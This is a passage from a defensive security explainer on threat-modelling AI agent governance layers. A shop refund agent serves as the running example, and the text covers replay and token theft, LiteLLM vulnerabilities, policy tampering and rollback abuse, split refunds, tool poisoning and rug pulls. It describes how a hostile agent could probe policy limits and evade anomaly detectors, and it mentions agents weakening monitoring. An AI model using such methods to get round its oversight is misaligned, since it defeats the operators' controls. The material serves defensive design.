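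ATM-1 sorts its attack vectors by severity but omits token theft. This looks like an oversight, because ATM-1 rates impersonating a trusted identity as critical, and stealing a token is probably the easiest way to do it.

### One approval, ten payments

In a *replay attack*, an attacker resends a recorded message without having to forge or even understand it. For example, an attacker might record the layer's approval of an $80 refund on its way to the tool proxy, then send nine more copies. If the proxy accepts all ten, the shop pays $800 although the engine approved only $80.

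The usual defence is a *nonce*, a value that the sender uses only once. The receiver keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and refuses repeats, so the shop pays $80. To keep this list from growing forever, the sender also timestamps each message, and the receiver refuses any message older than, say, 300 seconds. The receiver can then forget each nonce after 300 seconds, so at 20 requests a second the list holds 6,000 entries.

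The receiver has to store each nonce for as long as it would accept the message carrying it. If it accepts messages up to 600 seconds old but stores nonces for only 300, an attacker can replay a captured approval after 300 seconds.

A thief who has the token itself can get around both measures by writing new requests with fresh nonces. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard, deals with this by tying the token to a private key that never leaves the agent. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, and the agent signs a short proof for every request. Cullis uses DPoP in its gateway, which checks the following:

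| Part of the proof | What the gateway checks | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It comes from the key whose fingerprint is in the token | Use a token found in a log |
| Method and web address | They match the actual request | Take a proof made for one service to another |
| Time | It is recent | Save the proof for later |
| Unique identifier, which serves as the nonce | The gateway has not seen it before | Send the same request ten times |
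| Hash of the token | It matches the token in the request | Combine the proof with a different token |

None of these fields contains the refund amount. If someone intercepts a fresh request, changes $80 to $8,000 and forwards it before the original arrives, the proof will still look valid, so the encrypted connection has to prevent this tampering.

DPoP also fails if an intruder copies the private key from the agent's machine. According to Cullis, the intruder can then impersonate the agent until an administrator replaces the certificate. Cullis also doesn't automatically expire the records of retired agents, on the grounds that accidentally cutting off a working agent would do more harm. If a shop forgets to revoke its old support agent, that agent's identity therefore remains usable.

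Cullis acknowledges a further gap after a restart. The gateway stores each identifier for 300 seconds by default, but a restart clears these records and nothing restores them from permanent storage. Suppose an attacker captured 100 requests for $80 refunds in the four minutes before a restart. Each will work once more, which costs the shop up to $8,000. A single captured request gains the attacker only $80 per restart, because the gateway records its identifier the first time it is repeated and rejects further repeats.

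The gap is narrow because the attacker needs complete requests, which encryption should hide. But someone who can crash the gateway can choose when the gap opens. The shop could close it by refusing every proof dated before the restart. Honest agents would just sign new proofs.

DPoP protects the path from the agent to the ingress, but the $80 approval in the example travels inside the layer and needs separate protection. In AEGIS's *ATM-1 Security Properties & Assumptions* (2026), the engine signs each decision, which includes a hash of the request, the policy version and the risk factors. An attacker therefore can't attach the $80 approval to a $9,000 refund. But a copy of the approval still has a valid signature, so the tool proxy also needs a list of the approvals it has already used.

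### Malformed messages and CVE-2026-42208

The ingress has to read a message before it can determine whether the sender is honest. ATM-1 warns of arguments so large that they exhaust the layer's memory, and of input that makes the message parser run an attacker's code. Size limits and strict formats stop many such attacks, but a message can satisfy both and still contain text that does damage after it passes the ingress.

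In the spring of 2026, the LiteLLM gateway had a flaw in how it checked callers' keys, which it looks up in a database. A safe program sends the database a fixed query and passes the key separately, as data. One of LiteLLM's queries instead included the key in its own text, according to *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities. A caller could therefore send a "key" that the database would treat as part of the command, an attack called *SQL injection*.

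The request reached this query through the gateway's error handling. OSV's entry suggests turning off error logs as a stopgap, so the dangerous lookup apparently ran while the gateway was logging a failed request. SecurityWeek quotes the security company Sysdig: "The call happens before authentication (auth) is decided". Anyone who could connect to the gateway could therefore attempt the attack.

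The flaw, CVE-2026-42208, affected LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* dates the fix, version 1.83.7, to 19 April. The global advisory database listed the flaw on 24 April. Sysdig's Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reported an attack 36 hours after disclosure, which puts it early on 26 April. The attacker targeted the three LiteLLM tables with the most valuable secrets instead of using a generic scanning tool, so whoever wrote the requests had studied the product.

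The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 8 May. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, gives 11 May as the deadline for federal agencies to act. By then the fix was three weeks old. Operators who watched LiteLLM's releases had about a week to act before the first known attack, while those who relied on the global database had a day and a half.

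A successful attacker can read the keys that the gateway issues and later use one to get through the ingress, because the key is genuine. According to NVD, the attacker may also be able to change the database, perhaps including the list of valid identities. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's notice to its users, Dholakia and Jaffer told operators to upgrade and to search the database's query history for signs of an attack. They didn't tell operators to replace their keys. An operator who finds such signs should replace every credential in the database, because upgrading doesn't invalidate stolen keys.

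ATM-1 rates malformed messages as medium severity and leaves them to standard controls. GitHub scored the severity of this flaw 9.3 out of 10. Medium seems too low for a component whose database stores the keys to everything behind it.

### Headers that the caller writes

A web request carries headers, short labelled fields that describe the request, and callers can put almost anything in them. This is dangerous when a program assumes that only a trusted component could have set a particular header. For example, the shop's login server might add the header "role: supervisor" to requests from supervisors. If outsiders can reach the ingress directly, they can add the same header and approve their own refunds.

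Cullis removes every incoming header that starts with its own prefix before any other code reads it, and takes the agent's identity from the signed proof and the registry. A risk remains in the systems around the gateway, because a tool server or a plugin installed by the operator may trust a different header, such as one that names the user. Cullis asks operators to document which headers each of these systems trusts.

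A header can affect access checks even if it isn't meant to be a credential. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) describes a LiteLLM flaw that, under specific conditions, let a caller without a key reach protected management functions. To identify the requested function, LiteLLM's authentication code used an address that Starlette, the web library underneath, had rebuilt from the Host header, where the caller names the site it wants. Presumably the code checked one address while the server used another to deliver the request. The safest design uses the same address for both. Wiz notes that attackers can combine a Host-header flaw in Starlette itself with CVE-2026-42271, a command injection flaw in LiteLLM.

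### CVE-2026-59822 and the empty identity

The Authorization header in a request to LiteLLM's MCP gateway usually contains a LiteLLM key. But some tool servers handle logins themselves through OAuth2, a standard for granting one service limited access to another. For these servers, the header contains the caller's OAuth2 token, which the gateway passes along.

In versions before 1.84.0, the gateway first tested the value as a LiteLLM key. If the test failed, the gateway treated the value as an OAuth2 token and continued with an empty identity. Corgea, a security company that analysed the code, points out that the gateway never checked whether the requested tool server used OAuth2. A caller could therefore get in with an invented token. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), such a caller could list and call the configured MCP tools.

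Suppose the shop's layer has the same fault, and someone sends a proposal for a $90 refund with a meaningless token. The key check correctly rejects the token, but the ingress still passes the proposal on, with no caller name attached. The shop then pays the refund if the registry allows every caller that has passed the ingress to use `issue_refund`, but not if it lists only the support agent.

Accounts of the real flaw differ on how much access it gave. Wiz, which discovered it, describes full MCP access, while Expert Insights' report on Wiz's research describes access only to tools that the organisation had left open. The narrower account suggests that strict registry entries would have contained much of the damage.

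Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822* dates the disclosure to 30 June 2026. The official record, CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026), followed on 8 July and already named 1.84.0 as the fixed version. On 9 July, CISA noted in the record that it knew of no exploitation but that attackers could automate the attack. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 2 September, and CyberExperts gives the deadline for federal agencies as 16 September.

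The date of the first attack is unclear because Wiz recorded exploitation on its honeypots but doesn't say when it began. The one request Wiz published is a probe for a list of models, sent with a single-character token. It isn't a tool call, and it doesn't go to the MCP address where the flaw lies. CISA's listing is stronger evidence that attackers used the flaw, though it doesn't show what they did with it.

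LiteLLM 1.84.0 identifies the tool server first and allows the fallback only if that server uses OAuth2. If the gateway can't identify the server, or if a request names several servers and any of them uses another method, it refuses. On the OAuth2 route, LiteLLM still admits callers it has not identified and relies on the tool server to reject bad tokens. An organization that uses this route should check that its tool servers reject them.

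The design fault is a fallback that fails open. The key check rejected the request, but code written for compatibility accepted it anyway. This fault is easy to miss in a review because each part of the code has a sensible purpose and the main check works when tested alone. A safer rule is that only a successful check may create an identity. If the shop wants to keep answering customers while its identity store is down, it can define a separate emergency identity that may use only `read_order`.

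### Flooding

An attacker can also send more requests than the ingress can handle. Cullis limits how many requests each agent may make, caps their size and rejects some when its database slows down. It also limits how many times each address can try to enrol new agents. A gateway that runs as several processes needs a shared counter, which Cullis offers, because four processes that each allow an agent 60 requests a minute would together allow 240.

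These limits can't fully protect the gateway from its own agents. According to Cullis, a determined attacker with valid credentials can still overload the gateway, and a stolen administrator token gets around the limit on enrolment. For the shop, the immediate result would be delayed refunds.

The damage can be much worse if the layer fails open under load. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) examines a LiteLLM setting that lets requests through when the database is unavailable. With this setting on, a caller without a valid key received the administrator's identity whenever the gateway couldn't reach its database. An attacker who could knock out the database could then take control of the gateway. It is reasonable to keep an outage of the key database from stopping every model call in the company, but that doesn't require giving unknown callers the highest rights in the system.

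### Gateways with a default key or none

Many attackers don't need a software flaw, because some gateways accept a default key or require no authentication. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 internet-accessible LiteLLM gateways. Expert Insights reports that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key that appears throughout LiteLLM's quickstart guides. Of these, 191 required no authentication at all, and the other 103 required a key but accepted the default. When Wiz reported its results, two common installation methods for LiteLLM still used this default.

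The figures on default keys cover only gateways exposed to the internet, not those inside company networks. Some of the 294 may have been abandoned experiments with nothing valuable behind them, but attackers do look for gateways that use default keys. On Wiz's honeypots, intruders used the default key to ask the model behind the gateway for its name. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, run up charges on the victim's account or move on.

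Even a careful threat model of the ingress does little to protect an operator who never changes the default key. The installer could remove most of this risk by generating a random key for each gateway and refusing to start the gateway without one.

### Agents that act for someone else

Even when a request really comes from the support agent, the agent's credential doesn't show which customer it is acting for. If Maria asks for a refund on Tom's order, the request still comes from a genuine agent, uses a permitted tool and is for less than $100. The layer can refuse it only if it also receives Maria's identity from a source the agent can't alter, such as the shop's login system, and compares it with the customer on the order. Cullis can trace a call to an agent and its key, but its guidance for customers who want to trace calls to individual people is to connect their own login system.

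The channel through which people talk to an agent may not identify them reliably. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. OpenClaw, the framework Ash ran on, now grades sender identifiers from "verified" through "asserted" and "unverified" to "mutable". A display name would presumably count as "mutable". OpenClaw requires at least "asserted" by default, but according to its threat model, some channels remain open to spoofing.

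Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026), a draft standard for the identity of AI agents, requires authority to narrow at each step. Suppose a supervisor who may refund up to $500 lets a support agent refund up to $100, and the support agent hands a case to a claims agent with a limit of $40. The claims agent may pay at most $40 on that case, the smallest of the three limits. A separate permission to pay $300 in warranty cases doesn't raise the claims agent's limit on this one.

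To enforce this, the layer needs a record of the whole chain. A compromised agent might hide a link or name a supervisor who never delegated anything, so AIAM-1 has the governance system, not the agent, sign the record of who authorised whom. AEGIS rates the remaining risk as low because a forger would first have to compromise the governance system. That rating is fair for a standard about agents, but an organisation that treats the layer itself as a target has to include the signing key in its list of assets.

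Narrowing also doesn't prevent an agent from combining permissions it holds from different sources. In AEGIS's example, an agent is allowed to query patient records for a hospital and to export data for a research institute. It uses both permissions to export the patient records, although neither organisation agreed to that transfer. The layer can block the combination only if someone has written a policy that anticipates it, and AEGIS rates the remaining risk as medium. The draft leaves the broader problem of delegation between organisations to a later version.

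Revoking authority also takes time. If the shop revokes the support agent's rights, the claims agent should lose the rights it got from the support agent too, but every copy of the gateway has to receive the update first. AEGIS rates this risk as low because a guaranteed maximum delay limits it, but the rating should depend on the tool. With a 30-second delay and two $100 refunds a second, a revoked agent could still pay out $6,000. For `issue_refund`, the layer should check the central record immediately before each payment, even if that makes refunds slightly slower.

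## What can go wrong with the policies and the engine that applies them?

Once the layer has identified the support agent, the policy engine compares the proposed refund with the $100 limit. A bad refund can still get through. Someone may have changed the limit to $10,000, or the engine may never have loaded the file that contains it. The rule as written may permit more than the shop intended. Even if the rule is sound and the engine applies it correctly, it may check each refund separately, which lets a thief collect fifty refunds of $99.

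Keeping these failures separate is useful because a defence against one often doesn't prevent the others. For example, a signature check can reveal that someone altered a limit, but it won't catch a rule that was badly written before it was signed.

### Altered policies

ATM-1 rates policy tampering as critical. AEGIS lists direct edits to the policy file, rewritten version histories and unsafe deployment scripts as ways to do it. The main defence is a digital signature. The shop signs the policy file with a private key, and the engine verifies the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. If an intruder without the private key changes 100 to 10,000 in the file, the signature becomes invalid.

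A valid signature doesn't show that a policy is current. Suppose the shop lowered its refund limit from $500 to $100 in March. The old file still has a valid signature, so an intruder could put it back and collect $450 refunds. ATM-1 therefore also requires the file's version number to match the one the engine expects. AEGIS includes the version in every signed decision, so an investigator can find out which limit applied to a suspicious refund. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a research prototype that instead records a hash of all the loaded rules with each decision. This also works if someone changes the rules without changing the version number.

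ATM-1 requires two people to approve any policy change in production and sends an automatic alert showing what changed. Two colluding administrators can defeat this safeguard, as AEGIS (2026) acknowledges, and the same is true of Cullis's version. A more common failure is probably an approver who skims a long change. The alert helps with that if it puts the most consequential edits at the top, such as a value changed from 100 to 10,000.

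### Drift detection and rollback

Drift is a difference between the policy the shop approved and the one the engine is using. To detect it, AEGIS (2026) stores a hash of the approved policy in the layer's configuration, and the engine compares it with the hash of the policy it loads. Computing a hash requires no secret, so an intruder who can edit both the policy and the configuration can raise the limit and replace the stored hash with the new policy's hash, and the hashes will still match.

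The check still catches accidental changes and intruders who can reach only the policy file. To catch intruders with wider access, the expected hash has to be stored where they can't change it, such as on a separate machine with different administrators. The public key needs the same protection, because an intruder who can replace it can sign their own policies.

If the hashes differ, ATM-1's engine stops making decisions until an operator approves a policy. An attacker can therefore stop every refund in the shop by changing a single character in the policy file, without forging anything. It would be better for the shop if the engine kept using the last verified policy from memory, ignored the altered file and raised an alert. Refunds up to $100 would then continue. The engine would also need a verified copy of the policy elsewhere in case it restarts, and it should still halt if the intruder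 may have reached its memory.

ATM-1 also provides for automatic rollback to the "last known good" policy version, which drift, a failed signature, or three or more alerts within an hour can trigger. Drift also causes a halt, and AEGIS doesn't explain how the two responses fit together. The more serious problem is that an old policy can contain permissions that the shop has since revoked.

Suppose version 11 of the policy lets the claims agent issue refunds. The shop removes that permission in version 12 because a thief has copied the agent's credential. The thief then sends bursts of odd requests until three alerts go off and the layer returns to version 11. This restores the refund permission without the thief needing the policy file or the signing key.

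ATM-1 is open to this attack because it keeps agents' permissions in the policy. AEGIS's sample configuration requires approval for a rollback, which would help if the approver could see which permissions it would restore. It would be more reliable to keep revocations in a separate list that the engine applies to every policy version and a rollback never changes.

### Policies that never load

The engine can also run without any effective rules. Microsoft lists four configuration states in which AGT does this, and credits the list to a red-team analysis (testers looking for ways to defeat a system) by Periculo.

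| State | Effect | Microsoft's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No policies loaded | The engine allows every action by default. | Always load policies, and use strict mode, which denies anything that no rule allows. |
| Permissive mode in production | The engine allows every action by default. | Use this mode only for development and testing. |
| A tool registered under an unexpected name | A rule for `issue_refund` doesn't match the tool. | Use strict mode, and match patterns instead of exact names. |
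| Governance module imported but not configured | The agent's program contains AGT, but AGT has no rules to enforce. | Run the toolkit's diagnostic commands. |

According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the governance dashboard can show "governed" for an agent whose developer forgot to load the policy files. Microsoft said it was working on a start-up warning and an indicator of whether rules are in force.

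These states are dangerous because legitimate work continues. If the shop's engine allows everything, every legitimate $60 refund succeeds and nobody complains. If the engine instead denies everything that no rule allows, as AgenticRei does, losing the rules blocks every refund, and the support staff will notice within minutes.

A small mistake in a policy file can have the same effect as a missing file. *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes a typo that silently disables every deny rule. AGT includes checks that validate policy files before release, but they find these files by looking for words like "policy" in the name, so they would miss one called `refund-limits.yaml`. The engine may also fail to load a valid file, so the shop should test the running engine too. Each time it starts, the layer could submit a $60 refund and a $101 refund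 for a dummy order, and refuse real traffic unless the engine allows the first and holds the second.

### What the rule says and what its author meant

The engine can load the correct policy file and still permit actions that the policy's author never wanted. In an example from AEGIS, a company wants its analysts to query logs for troubleshooting, but the written rule leaves out the purpose, so an analyst who copies the logs to steal data satisfies it. Adding a "purpose" field would help little because the requester fills it in. In one attack listed in ATM-1, the attacker labels the theft "operational analysis".

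The shop's rule has a similar gap. It compares the refund with $100 but not with the price of the order, so a customer who paid $20 for a lamp can get $95 back. The shop can fix this easily because the price is in the order record. Other rules depend on facts that never reach the layer. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines actions that break a rule although nothing in the agent's context reveals the violation. For example, if the shop's fraud team freezes an order in a separate system, the freeze may not appear in the agent's context or in the data sent to an engine that receives only an order number and an amount. The paper proposes checking each action against a model of the organisation's current data, which is sensible as long as someone keeps that data up to date.

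Some gaps come from the policy language. In most engines, a rule about medical data must list every type of record it covers, so a new type is unprotected until somebody adds it. In Joshi and colleagues' AgenticRei, a policy author can declare that a children's cancer record is a kind of health record, and a ban on reading health records then covers it automatically, but somebody still has to classify each new type correctly. AgenticRei also lets policy authors state which rule takes precedence in a conflict, whereas in a simple list the outcome may depend on which rule comes first.

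ATM-1 contains what looks like a gap of this kind. Its anomaly detector responds to requests at unusual hours with an action called `increase_escalation_threshold`. Read literally, this raises the risk score a request needs before anyone reviews it, although the aim is presumably to make such requests reach a human reviewer more easily, and signing the rule would only preserve the mistake.

Tests can miss the difference too. ATM-1 assumes that the engine is correct, and AEGIS supports this assumption with tests that cover more than 95% of the decision branches. But coverage shows only that a test reached a branch. Refunds of $60 and $240 reach both branches of the shop's rule, and both tests would still pass if someone had typed 200 instead of 100. Testing refunds of $100 and $100.01 would catch this mistake.

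*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends that new policies first run in a mode that records violations without blocking anything. This is a good way to find rules that are too strict, but it is less useful for finding rules that are too lax, since activity during that period may not include an attack. For sensitive actions, AEGIS accepts the remaining gap only if a person is involved in the decision.

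### Fifty refunds of $99

Fifty refunds of $99 come to $4,950, and each is under the $100 limit. If the shop added a daily cap of $500, the engine would allow five refunds, totalling $495, and stop the sixth. But a thief who took one refund a day for fifty days would stay under both limits and still get $4,950.

The cap can still fail if its counter resets at midnight, because the thief can take five refunds at 11:55 p.m. and five more at 12:05 a.m., or $990 in ten minutes. A sliding 24-hour window prevents this. The shop also has to decide whose refunds count toward the cap. If the cap is per customer, a thief can open fifty accounts and use each one once. A $500 cap on all of the support agent's refunds would limit that theft, but it would also block the ninth $60 refund of the day even if every customer were honest.

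Several caps work better than one. If the shop also limits each customer's refunds to $1,000 in 90 days, the patient thief's eleventh refund fails. A much higher cap on the agent's daily total would limit the damage from a thief with many accounts.

A detection threshold can easily be set where it misses the attack it is meant to catch. ATM-1's detector raises an alarm when requests return more than 100 gigabytes within 12 hours. But one of ATM-1's own examples is a thief who takes 1 gigabyte an hour, or 12 gigabytes per window, so the detector would raise no alarm during the six weeks it takes to steal a terabyte. It would also miss ATM-1's example of 100 agents that together extract 100 gigabytes, because the total has to exceed 100. The figures are illustrative, but a company could easily copy them into a real configuration.

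Many engines can't apply a cap on their own. Tallam points out that general-purpose policy engines are designed to decide each request independently. AGT integrations can add simple counters. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to one integration, shows a rule that permits `send_email` only while the number of calls in the session is below five. If every customer conversation starts a new session, a similar rule for refunds wouldn't stop an agent from issuing one refund in each of fifty conversations.

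In June 2026, Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification, which the next version of AGT will use as its policy language. Each check runs independently, so the software that hosts the agent has to supply earlier tool calls in a "snapshot". If the host omits a refund, the rule can't count it. The shop should therefore calculate totals from a record that the agent can't edit, such as the tool proxy's list of payments.

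### Policies that depend on the path

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper with the subtitle *Policies on Paths*, gives a general form for rules like these. It defines a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ) with four inputs:

- *A* is the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- *P* is the path, meaning the steps the agent has already taken in this task.
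- *s* is the proposed action and its arguments, such as `issue_refund` for $99.
- *Σ* is the state that the organisation shares across agents and tasks, such as today's total refunds.

The result is a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1. Checking the $100 limit also requires the action's arguments. Enforcing a rule that the agent must read an order before refunding it requires the path. The daily cap requires the shared state, because fifty refunds in fifty conversations produce fifty short paths that each look normal.

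The paper combines the results of several policies by multiplying the probabilities that each is not violated and subtracting the product from 1. If three policies each return a violation probability of 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.49. An engine that blocks at 0.4 would then refuse an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula is correct only if the policies are independent. If three policies all raise their scores because an action happens late at night, the formula counts the same evidence three times.

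The engine needs little computing power to track the path, because it can keep a short summary, such as the number of steps and whether a person has approved anything, instead of rereading the whole path each time. The shared state is harder to manage. Suppose five copies of the engine each see that the shop has refunded $396 to a customer today. Five more requests for $99 arrive at once, one at each copy. Every copy calculates a total of $495 and allows its refund, so the customer ends up with $891. The paper's reference implementation updates its copies with a delay and may miss such violations when many agents act at once. To prevent them, the copies must reserve the money in one central record before anyone pays, which adds some delay and makes that record a single point of failure.

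The scores are also hard to verify. A score of 0.7 should mean that 7 in 10 actions with that score are violations, but checking this requires a large set of past actions labelled by people. No large enough set exists, so the reference implementation treats its scores as measures of severity instead. The paper reports no experiments, and its formula is best seen as a way to work out what information a rule needs.

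The most important consequence for a threat model is that the history becomes an asset to protect. Anyone who can reset the daily total can get around the cap without invalidating the policy file's signature.

### How well do rules about history work?

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on recorded agent runs. Some runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether injected text can misdirect agents handling banking, email and similar tasks. Others came from STAC, a set of 483 attacks made up of individually harmless steps. The researchers wrote five general rules, such as requiring approval before a payment or deletion, and used a monitoring program to check the recordings for violations.

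The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of the honest AgentDojo runs. In the banking tasks, which most resemble the refund desk, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of honest runs. A shop could not use these rules, because they would stop about four out of five honest customers.

These results are weak evidence against rules about history, though, because the recordings hardly tested such rules. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so a rule that flags payments without an earlier approval flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts.

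Rules could separate attacks from honest payments more accurately when the logs showed where a payee's details came from. But an attacker can plant false history, and one planted line defeated a simple check of the payee's origin in 94–99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each payee to the lookup that returned it stopped this attack without reducing detection or flagging more honest runs. The shop can likewise accept an order number only if `read_order` returned it in this conversation, not merely because it appears in the customer's email.

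Rules can be more precise if the engine knows the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a separate policy for each task before the agent reads any outside text. If the user asks the agent to refund "the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions, and can then send money only to a listed sender and in a listed amount. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether each policy would permit the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, while agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without restrictions. Simple lists of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks on Toolathlon.

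Sapien would not stop the fifty refunds, because each policy covers only one task. It also assumes that whoever writes the request is entitled to what they request, but in the shop that person is a customer, who may be the thief. The shop could write the task description itself, but a vague one such as "resolve this complaint" would produce a policy that permits a great deal.

### Several agents acting together

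If the shop runs a support agent, a claims agent and a returns agent, each with its own $500 daily cap, one thief can get $495 from each, or $1,485 a day. A shared counter prevents this if all three agents use it and it identifies the customer the same way for each.

Information flows are harder to control than sums of money. In an example from *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a bank separates an advisory agent, which knows about a secret deal, from a trading agent. The advisory agent reads the deal file and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but information may have crossed the barrier between them. A layer that tracks each agent separately can't detect the possible leak.

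*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system whose rules can follow dependencies from one agent to another, so *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is too sweeping when it criticises existing enforcement for covering only single agents. A FORGE rule could block an email because it draws on a summary that a different agent made from the deal file. As with the exported patient records, this works only if someone anticipated the combination. It remains unclear how much history should pass between agents. The layer misses violations if too little passes, but if everything does, after a few exchanges every agent will count as having seen the deal file and none will be able to email a client.

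*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (March 2026) assumes that agents don't deliberately plan around the governance layer, and calls this assumption reasonable but fragile. The assumption looks more fragile since OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its monitoring. An agent that does plan around the rules will first try to learn what they are.

### What the engine's answers reveal

The easiest way to learn a rule is to test it. An attacker who knows only that the shop's limit is below $1,000 can find it to the dollar in ten requests by halving the range each time. The engine holds requests for $500, $250 and $125 and allows $62 and $93. It then holds $109 and $101 and allows $97, $99 and $100. The attacker now knows the limit is $100 and has collected $451, which is below the $500 daily cap.

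Detailed answers help an attacker learn the policy's limits faster. Sapien explains each refusal so that an honest agent can correct its mistake, but a hostile agent can use the same explanation. ATM-1 reveals the risk score only when it approves a request, and an attacker can use that score to see how much room is left before ATM-1 refuses.

ATM-1's detector is unlikely to flag the ten requests. In AEGIS's sample settings, the engine normally approves 85% of an agent's requests, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and an alert requires a change of three standard deviations, or 15 points. If the attacker adds these ten requests to 200 normal ones, the approval rate falls only to about 83%. A rate of 100% is exactly 15 points above normal, so an agent that has learned to stay within the rules can have 99% of its requests approved without causing an alert. The five held requests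 are a better clue, if one supervisor sees them all.

Response times could also reveal something about the rules. In ATM-1's example, an engine with 1,000 rules takes 100 milliseconds, and the exact time shows which rule matched. AEGIS cites no experiment or incident to support this threat, and says that an attacker may need thousands of measurements to learn about a policy that is often public anyway. One of its documents lists roughly constant evaluation times as a current protection, but another lists no preventive control.

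Published speeds suggest the attack would be difficult against simple rules. Microsoft puts policy evaluation in AGT at under 0.1 milliseconds and a network round trip in a distributed deployment at 1 to 10 milliseconds. If random network delays have a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, the average response time over 10,000 requests is still uncertain by about 0.01 milliseconds, which may be as large as the difference between two rules. The attack is more realistic if the agent runs on the same machine as the engine, or if some rules trigger slow work. For example, if refunds above $50 require a fraud check that takes half a second, a few requests will reveal the $50 threshold.

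The shop should therefore assume that thieves know its rules, and add a check that still works when they do. It could send a random 5% of refunds under $100 to a supervisor. The chance that all fifty $99 refunds escape review is then 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* requires that the same inputs always give the same decision, so that auditors can reproduce it. The engine can still meet this requirement if it computes each random choice from the request's identifier and a secret key. Thieves can't predict the choice without the key, which auditors can use to recalculate it.

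## What can go wrong with the registry of tools and permissions?

The policy engine can hold a $240 refund only if it can identify the call as a refund, which it does using the capability registry. Three components use different fields of each registry entry. The agent's model picks a tool by its description, the policy engine matches rules to the tool's name, and the tool proxy sends the call to the tool's address. An attacker who controls one field can therefore feed false data to one component while the others work correctly.

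### What an entry holds

Zhu and colleagues give a sample OpenPort entry for a tool that permanently deletes a transaction. Besides a name and description, it contains the formats of the input and output, the permissions an agent needs, a risk class and a flag that requires confirmation. The shop's entry for `issue_refund` might look like this:

| Field | Value | What a wrong value can do |
|---|---|---|
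| Name | `issue_refund` | The $100 rule no longer matches the tool. |
| Description | "Refunds a customer's order" | The model misuses this tool or another one. |
| Input schema, the arguments the tool accepts | Order number, amount | The layer accepts an extra argument, such as a bank account, that no rule checks. |
| Address | The payment provider's server | The proxy sends the payment key to a stranger. |
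| Risk class | High | Refunds skip the supervisor. |
| Grants | Support agent | An agent that has no business with refunds can issue them. |

OpenPort has three risk classes. Low covers reads and trivially reversible actions, medium covers limited changes, and high covers destructive changes and bulk exports. If the shop lets low-risk tools run without approval, whoever sets the refund tool's class decides whether a supervisor sees a refund, so the tool's maker shouldn't set it.

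A bad server address can do harm before the agent calls any tool, because the software may have to log in to the server first. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious server could redirect this login exchange and steal credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the SDK fix the flaw.

### Hostile descriptions

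Tyk's *MCP server governance* defines *tool poisoning* as hiding instructions in a tool's name, description or input schema. The model reads this text when it chooses a tool, so the instructions can work even if the poisoned tool never runs. SoftwareSeni's *MCP Server Security* gives an example in which a harmless-looking utility contains an instruction to add a hidden recipient whenever the model uses `send_email`, a tool from a different server.

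The shop's layer can stop that attack with a rule that emails may go only to the customer on the order, because the extra recipient appears in the call's arguments. An instruction in a description to round small refunds up to $100 is harder to catch, because the call satisfies the refund rule even when a customer who asked for $60 gets $100.

Poisoned descriptions seem to be rare in public registries. Li and Gao studied six registries for *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025). Their tool flagged only 18 of 67,057 servers for suspicious descriptions, and 833 as vulnerable, according to Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026). The true number of poisoned descriptions could be higher if the tool misses many. But attackers can also use methods that are harder to notice. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025),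 researchers built 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. A common scanner, mcp-scan, detected four, all with poisoned descriptions.

The shop can avoid most of this problem by writing its own tool descriptions and never showing the makers' text to the model. This is hardly practical for a registry of three thousand tools, but a shop with three could do it in a morning.

### Tools that change after approval

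A tool's maker can submit a harmless definition and change it after approval. *Exposed by Design* (2026) discusses this attack, known as a *rug pull*. The usual defence is to pin the definition. When a reviewer approves the tool, the layer stores a hash of its name, description, schema and address, and withholds the tool if a later definition doesn't match.

Pinning tool definitions causes many false alarms. AppSec Santa ran mcp-scan on 33 servers and got 33 reports of changed definitions, most of them benign. Schipper, who runs a scanner, counted an average of 3,657 releases a day among 74,101 servers, or about one per server every 20 days. At that rate, an organization using 20 outside servers would see about one new release a day, although many releases don't change the definitions. A reviewer who has to approve a reworded sentence every day will soon stop reading the changes.

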